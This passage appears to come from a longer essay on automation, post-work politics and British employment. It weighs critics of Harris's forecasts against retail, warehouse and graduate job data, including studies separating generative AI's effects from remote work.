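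Another letter appeared under the headline "Robot revolution could give us bread and roses". The slogan comes from the American labour movement of the 1910s, in which bread stood for wages and roses for the things that make life worth living. The journalist Paul Mason had already expressed much the same hope in his 2015 book *Postcapitalism*. Mason (2021) still called automation the route to human liberation in *Labour must embrace a post-work future or condemn itself to irrelevance*.

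Harris had more sympathy with this than his headlines suggest, since he wanted the three-day weekend and opposed slowing the machines down. The difficulty is who gets the benefit. If robots let a picker handle a quarter more orders an hour, Ocado could afford the four-day week at the old weekly wage, or it could keep the five-day week and employ fewer pickers.

### Better jobs or less work

Several academics think post-work politics, which prepares for a society where paid employment matters less, gives up the fight for better jobs. Pitts and Dinerstein (2017), in *Postcapitalism, Basic Income and the End of Work*, object that it would replace a wage, which workers can legally fight over, with a payment the state controls. People living on a basic income can't strike for more money as warehouse staff can, because they have no labour to withhold from the Treasury. They can vote, though, and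 British governments have been careful not to upset pensioners, who can't strike either.

In *Capitalism, Technology and Work*, Thompson (2020) notes that even low-paid care workers often say they find the work satisfying, though they dislike the pay and conditions. He also cites research on unemployed people who found work. Those who got good jobs saw big improvements in their mental health, but those whose jobs were bad in two or more respects did no better than people who stayed unemployed. He proposes regulating employers more tightly, making it easier for unions to organise and putting workers on company boards.

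He calls a universal four-day week "too blunt an instrument". About one worker in ten would accept a pay cut to work less, but many others want more hours, and a four-day week does not help someone whose employer offers only 16 hours a week. Thompson says 14.6% of British workers are in part-time jobs against their will, though that looks more like a share of part-time workers than of all workers.

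The journalist James Bloodworth reached a similar view by working in a warehouse, a call centre and social care, and as an Uber driver. Prospect's *Forget fantasies of "full automation"* (2018), a review of his book *Hired*, praised him for taking "the boring stuff" seriously, such as toilet breaks and the rules on agency staff. Demands on these issues are small compared with a basic income, but a union could win some of them this year.

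The criticism fits Harris's 2016 essay fairly well. He wanted to get beyond "the old gospel of hard graft", and his list included nothing about wages or conditions. The criticism fits his January 2018 proposals much less, because investment in poor towns and taxes on land don't require anyone to give up on work. Hester and Stronge, writing for the think tank Autonomy, complain that Pitts and Dinerstein treat separate post-work positions as one. Harris holds only some of those positions, and he never demanded full automation. By November 2026 he was arguing that young people needed respect and decent pay, which is close to what Thompson wanted.

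### The charge of nostalgia

The blogger behind From Arse to Elbow thought the 2016 essay was deeply nostalgic. He said "traditional work" had never existed in the form Harris imagined. Jobs had always changed, he argued, and shelf-stacking and factory drudgery had always been more typical of working-class life than mining coal or rolling steel. In his view, Harris had mistaken a retired man's memories of Merthyr Tydfil for history, and then accused the left of nostalgia when he was the nostalgic one. Harris had written that supposedly radical people too often wanted to roll technology back, and the blogger noted that Harris cited no examples.

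That last point is a good one, because Corbyn and Smith wanted more jobs, which is different from wanting fewer machines. The blogger is also right that Harris's story of decline depends on the past having been better, and a few conversations outside a supermarket can't show that it was.

A job can be uncommon nationally and still support a particular town. Most British workers were never miners, but a pit closure could take away the best-paid work for miles around. Harris's proposals also show little nostalgia. He asked for a three-day weekend and evening classes for their own sake, which someone who wanted the steelworks back would be unlikely to do.

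## Objections to his forecast, and what has happened to British jobs since

Most replies to Harris concern his remedies. Two objections dispute the forecast itself, and they contradict each other. Optimists think new jobs will replace the ones that machines take. The economic historian Aaron Benanav thinks too few new jobs are arriving, but he doesn't think machines are the cause.

### New work or slow growth

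Simon Jenkins, another Guardian columnist, takes the optimistic view that technology creates new work as it ends old work. A machine that makes something cheaper to produce usually lowers its price. Customers then buy more of it, or spend what they save on something else, and somebody has to supply what they buy. The forecasts leave out this new work, which nobody can list in advance.

*Sociotechnical Change in British Supermarkets* (Winton, Howcroft and Rubery, 2025) describes how retailers in the 1970s expected barcodes and electronic tills to reduce the amount of work. Retail employment grew instead. The new tills recorded what people bought, retailers used the records to sell them more, and the extra sales needed extra staff.

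Benanav agrees with the pessimists that demand for workers is chronically weak. In a two-part essay for New Left Review, he blames the slowdown in economic growth since the 1970s, which he traces to a worldwide excess of industrial capacity. His argument rests on some simple arithmetic:

$$\text{growth in jobs}\approx\text{growth in output}-\text{growth in output per worker}$$

If output grows by 3% a year and output per worker by 2%, employment grows by about 1%. If both rates then fall to 1%, employment stops growing, even though machines are replacing labour more slowly than before. Someone who looked only at the shortage of jobs might blame technology, when the cause was weak demand for what workers produce.

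He also has an answer to the optimists. Farming employed 47% of Italy's workers and 25% of France's in 1950, but less than 5% in both countries by 2010. Nothing in the labour market guaranteed that other industries would create as many jobs as farming lost. When growth is slow, Benanav expects people who lose their jobs to end up with insecure work or too few hours, which he thinks is more likely than mass unemployment. Frey told Harris something similar about wages.

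Benanav concedes that machines can destroy jobs quickly in a particular industry, and calls them a possible "secondary cause" of weak demand for labour. Harris's argument could therefore still hold for the particular industries and towns he writes about. Robots could explain why a warehouse needs fewer people, while slow growth explains why no other employer moves in when the warehouse closes.

The national totals seem to support Jenkins more than anyone who expected jobs to run out. Britain had 36.8 million jobs in March 2026, 98,000 (0.3%) fewer than a year earlier, according to the ONS (2026), the official statistics agency. The CBI (2026), an employers' group, reported in July that unemployment had been 4.9% in the spring. But one industry can lose many jobs even when the national total is healthy, and Harris was mainly worried about shops and warehouses.

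### Did the jobs go?

The British Retail Consortium forecast that Britain would have up to 900,000 fewer retail jobs by 2025, a loss that The Irish Times' *One-third of UK retail jobs to vanish by 2025* described as a third of the total. Britain had 2.8 million retail jobs in 2025, 383,000 fewer than in 2015, according to official figures in City AM's *UK risks ‘jobless generation’ as retail hiring plummets* (2026).

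That is a fall of 12%, and just over two-fifths of the consortium's figure. Any smaller loss fits the consortium's wording of "up to 900,000", but the headline about a third of jobs was wrong. Researchers at Lancaster University accepted the prediction far too early. They wrote in 2020 that events had already confirmed it, citing the loss of 57,000 retail jobs in 2019, which was about 6% of 900,000.

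Even so, 383,000 is a lot of jobs, and the decline has continued. The British Retail Consortium's *Retail employment falls as costs rise* (2026) gives an average of 2.79 million retail jobs for the year to March 2026, the lowest on record.

Warehousing, by contrast, has added jobs. About 440,000 people worked in the industry in 2025, 40% more than in 2011, while jobs across the economy rose by 14%, according to Warehouse News' *Warehousing sector larger than previously thought* (2026). The official count leaves out many warehouse workers employed by retailers and manufacturers. The Centre for Sustainable Road Freight's *Warehousing in the UK* (2023) used a broader measure and found 630,000 employees in warehouse and stock-control occupations in 2021.

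This growth is awkward for Harris, who expected machines to threaten warehouse jobs as well as shop jobs. But it doesn't make up for the losses in retail, since a 40% rise to 440,000 means about 125,000 extra jobs over 14 years, roughly a third of what retail lost in ten years.

Warehouses may still have automated while employment grew. The ONS (2022) found that the number of business premises in transport and storage almost doubled in the decade to 2021, but employment rose only 20%. It listed automation as one possible reason, along with worker shortages and a growing number of small businesses. The growth in small businesses probably explains much of the gap, because premises with fewer than five employees rose from 67% to 79% of the total. Without automation the industry might have hired more people, but these figures can't show how many.

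Another forecast from the time was that driverless cars would be on sale in 2021. Nobody in Britain could buy one that year, and it was 2024 before Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act, which set up a system for authorising them. Meanwhile, supermarkets came to rely on more human drivers. Winton and colleagues found that nine of the ten biggest food retailers made deals with outside platforms such as Deliveroo and Uber Eats between 2020 and 2022.

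Shops without checkouts also disappointed. Amazon had planned 3,000 stores where customers could pick up goods and walk out, while cameras and software worked out the bill. By 2023 it had 29 in the United States and 15 in London, and it later announced plans to abandon the technology because of its cost and operating problems.

The forecast that Ocado could lose half its staff within ten years runs until 2027. A fall in headcount wouldn't be enough to prove it right, because some of the fall could come from selling fewer groceries than Ocado planned for, rather than from robots. Ocado couldn't build automated warehouses fast enough to make full use of the boom in online shopping during the pandemic, and by the time it had opened two more, demand had fallen.

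### Machines or wages

Retailers tend to blame the government for their job losses. Tesco's headcount in Britain and Ireland fell by nearly 5,000 in a year, The Business Times (2026) reported. In December 2025, the Guardian's Richard Partington considered automation in shops together with the rising cost of employing people.

It makes sense to consider wage rises and automation together. Suppose a self-service till costs £12,000 a year and saves 1,000 hours of a cashier's time. Installing it would lose money for a shop that pays £11 an hour but save £1,000 a year for one that pays £13. If wages rise from £11 to £13 and the shop replaces the cashier with the till, both the wage rise and the till contributed to the job loss.

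Retail lost 398,000 jobs between early 2016 and early 2026, by the consortium's averages, and 332,000 of those had gone by early 2025. Employers' national insurance rose that April, so the increase can't have caused most of the decline. But retail lost 66,000 jobs in the year after early 2025, compared with an average of about 37,000 a year before then, so the tax rise may well have sped up the losses.

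The ONS reported that the wider category of wholesale, retail and vehicle repair lost 86,000 jobs in the year to March 2026, and that the whole fall was in self-employment. Supermarket cashiers are employees, so new tills don't seem to explain the fall. The ONS also warned about short-term changes in these figures and planned to revise them in September, so a single year is weak evidence.

Winton and her colleagues studied what supermarkets actually did. Between October 2019 and February 2021 they carried out 36 interviews, mostly with managers, workers and union officials connected to two food retailers, one with small convenience stores and the other with large out-of-town shops. They then collected more than 400 newspaper and trade-press articles from March 2020 to March 2023.

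Before the pandemic, both retailers were cutting staff hours, and one convenience store had lost half of its hours in four years. Managers cut hours mainly by reorganising work, with help from fairly simple technology. A team of 30 looked for small tasks to remove, such as counting the change in tills. Shop assistants had to cover several departments, and the larger retailer planned to remove human resources managers from its stores after introducing software to produce staff rotas.

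During the pandemic, supermarkets used more technology and also took on more workers. According to press reports, they hired more than 100,000 people in 2020, and Tesco tripled its capacity for online orders in six weeks. Workers walked round the shops picking the goods. Building robotic warehouses would have taken much longer, and the supermarkets could let temporary pickers go when demand fell. Tesco reportedly let go most of the 12,000 people it had taken on.

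The hiring rush is good evidence against the idea that a retailer will automate whatever it can. A supermarket with plenty of cheap labour may prefer to use it. But the increase in staff was largely temporary, and even during the rush the number of cashiers and checkout operators in Britain fell from 166,800 to 149,500 in a year. Total employment in food stores fell from 1,361,000 in 2002 to 968,000 in 2022.

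Winton and her colleagues warn against blaming that fall directly on technology, since retailers have also cut layers of management and reorganised shifts. But those changes are harder to separate from technology than they suggest. Software that writes a rota does work that someone was paid to do, and a handset that sends out the day's instructions lets a small shop run without a manager. Harris could reasonably count both as automation, though neither involves a robot.

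The study can't show how many jobs each cause removed, because it covers two companies in depth and the others through press reports, and the researchers didn't compare stores that had adopted a technology with similar stores that hadn't. Food shops also differ from the rest of retail because many customers like to see their vegetables before buying them.

The evidence for Benanav's explanation is mixed. Shop assistants and cashiers averaged 24.4 hours of work a week in 2006 and 22.8 in 2023, and the part-time share of food-store jobs rose from 64% to 70% in the two decades to 2022. This is the kind of underemployment he expects. But in retail as a whole, part-time jobs have fallen faster than full-time ones since 2015.

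### Graduates, young people and the regions

In 2017 and 2018 Harris expected people with few qualifications to lose most. Some of them have lost out, and the losses in shops may have fallen particularly on women. The TUC, the federation of trade unions, warns that closing high-street stores removes an important source of women's jobs, while the warehouse and delivery jobs that may replace those jobs go more often to men. Young people also lose out, because retail employs a disproportionate number of them.

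But graduates are now struggling too. Advertisements for graduate jobs on the recruitment site Indeed fell about 13% in a year, according to Retail Times' *Seasonal hiring remains subdued as sales and logistics roles top Christmas job* (2026). Total vacancies fell 4.2% in the year to spring 2026, according to the ONS. The two sources count different things over different months, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that graduates face a problem beyond the general fall in vacancies.

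Generative AI is an obvious possible cause. The economist Bouke Klein Teeselink analysed 75 million spells of employment in Britain and found that the firms most exposed to AI had cut employment by 4.5% within 18 months of ChatGPT's release. In *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story*, Serôdio contrasts this with a survey in which British firms estimated AI's effect on their employment over three years at just −0.14%.

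*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) attributes much of the apparent effect of AI on junior workers to working from home. Beginners learn more slowly when they rarely sit near their colleagues, and supervising them takes more of a senior person's time. A company with many people working from home therefore has less reason to hire a beginner, whether or not it uses AI.

The data comprised 243 million records of new hires, mostly from LinkedIn, and 407 million online job advertisements, covering Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. In all four countries, the junior share of new hires had fallen 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level.

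Each occupation received two scores. The AI score was the share of its tasks that people could do in half the time or less with generative AI. The remote-work score was the share of its job advertisements in 2021 and 2022 that offered at least some work from home. Accountants and software developers score highly on both, and electricians score low on both, so an economist who looks only at AI can easily mistake the effects of remote work for the effects of AI.

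Lambert and Schindler compared changes in hiring across occupations before and after the start of 2023, first using each score alone and then both together. They also repeated the comparison within firms. The figures below are percentage-point changes in the junior share of new hires for each standard deviation of exposure. A carpenter and a financial analyst are about two standard deviations apart on remote work.

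| Exposure | Score used alone | Both scores together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work, across occupations | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| Generative AI, across occupations | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Remote work, within firms | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| Generative AI, within firms | −1.59 | −0.45 |

The AI estimate shrinks by about 70% and the remote-work estimate hardly moves. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores, the estimate for AI alone is

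$$b_{\text{AI}}=\beta_{\text{AI}}+\rho\,\beta_{\text{remote}}$$

where each $\beta$ is an estimate from the version with both scores. The figures across occupations imply a correlation of about 0.65, which gives −0.41 + 0.65 × (−1.42), or −1.33. So roughly 0.9 points of the apparent AI effect are really the effect of remote work.

They also compared firms that had actually advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 with similar firms that hadn't. In the first group, the share of hires who were junior and the share of advertisements open to people with little experience were later both about 1 to 1.3 percentage points lower.

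Britain is a partial exception. Lambert and Schindler ran 16 separate tests by country, and AI and remote work both clearly predicted less junior hiring in only one, which covered new hires across British occupations. One such result in 16 could be chance, but it is a reason not to dismiss AI as a factor in Britain because of an average dominated by other countries.

The study also lacked a measure of which firms had adopted AI, though it had one for remote work. Its data stop in 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then. Lambert and Schindler say they haven't ruled out large effects of AI on employment.

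Youth unemployment was still above 16% in the quarter to June 2026, the CBI (2026) reported in August. Serôdio points out that young people have lost the most jobs in transport, retail, hospitality and communications, which score low for exposure to AI. He takes this as evidence that AI isn't the main cause. His argument is fair for generative AI, but indices of AI exposure don't measure exposure to self-service tills or warehouse robots, which Harris was writing about in 2017, so a shop can score low for AI and still automate.

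Serôdio also says that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software and finance, is still growing strongly. But according to the ONS, jobs in the information and communication sector fell 3.6% in the year to March 2026, the largest percentage fall of any sector. The two claims can both be true, because a sector includes many occupations.

The regional pattern has also differed from what forecasters expected. In 2016 the retail consortium expected the higher minimum wage to hit the North particularly hard and to have little effect on jobs in London and the South East, according to Logistics Manager's *Retailers to drive supply chain efficiencies says BRC*. But London had the largest annual fall in payrolled employees, 1.1%, and the highest unemployment rate, 7.2%, according to recent official figures reported by TechRound. Klein Teeselink also found the largest AI-related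 cuts there.

London has many of the office jobs that AI can help with, but it also has many restaurants and shops, and the regional totals don't separate them. The totals also don't show what happened to warehouse workers in Oldham, because a region can do well even when one of its towns loses its biggest employer.
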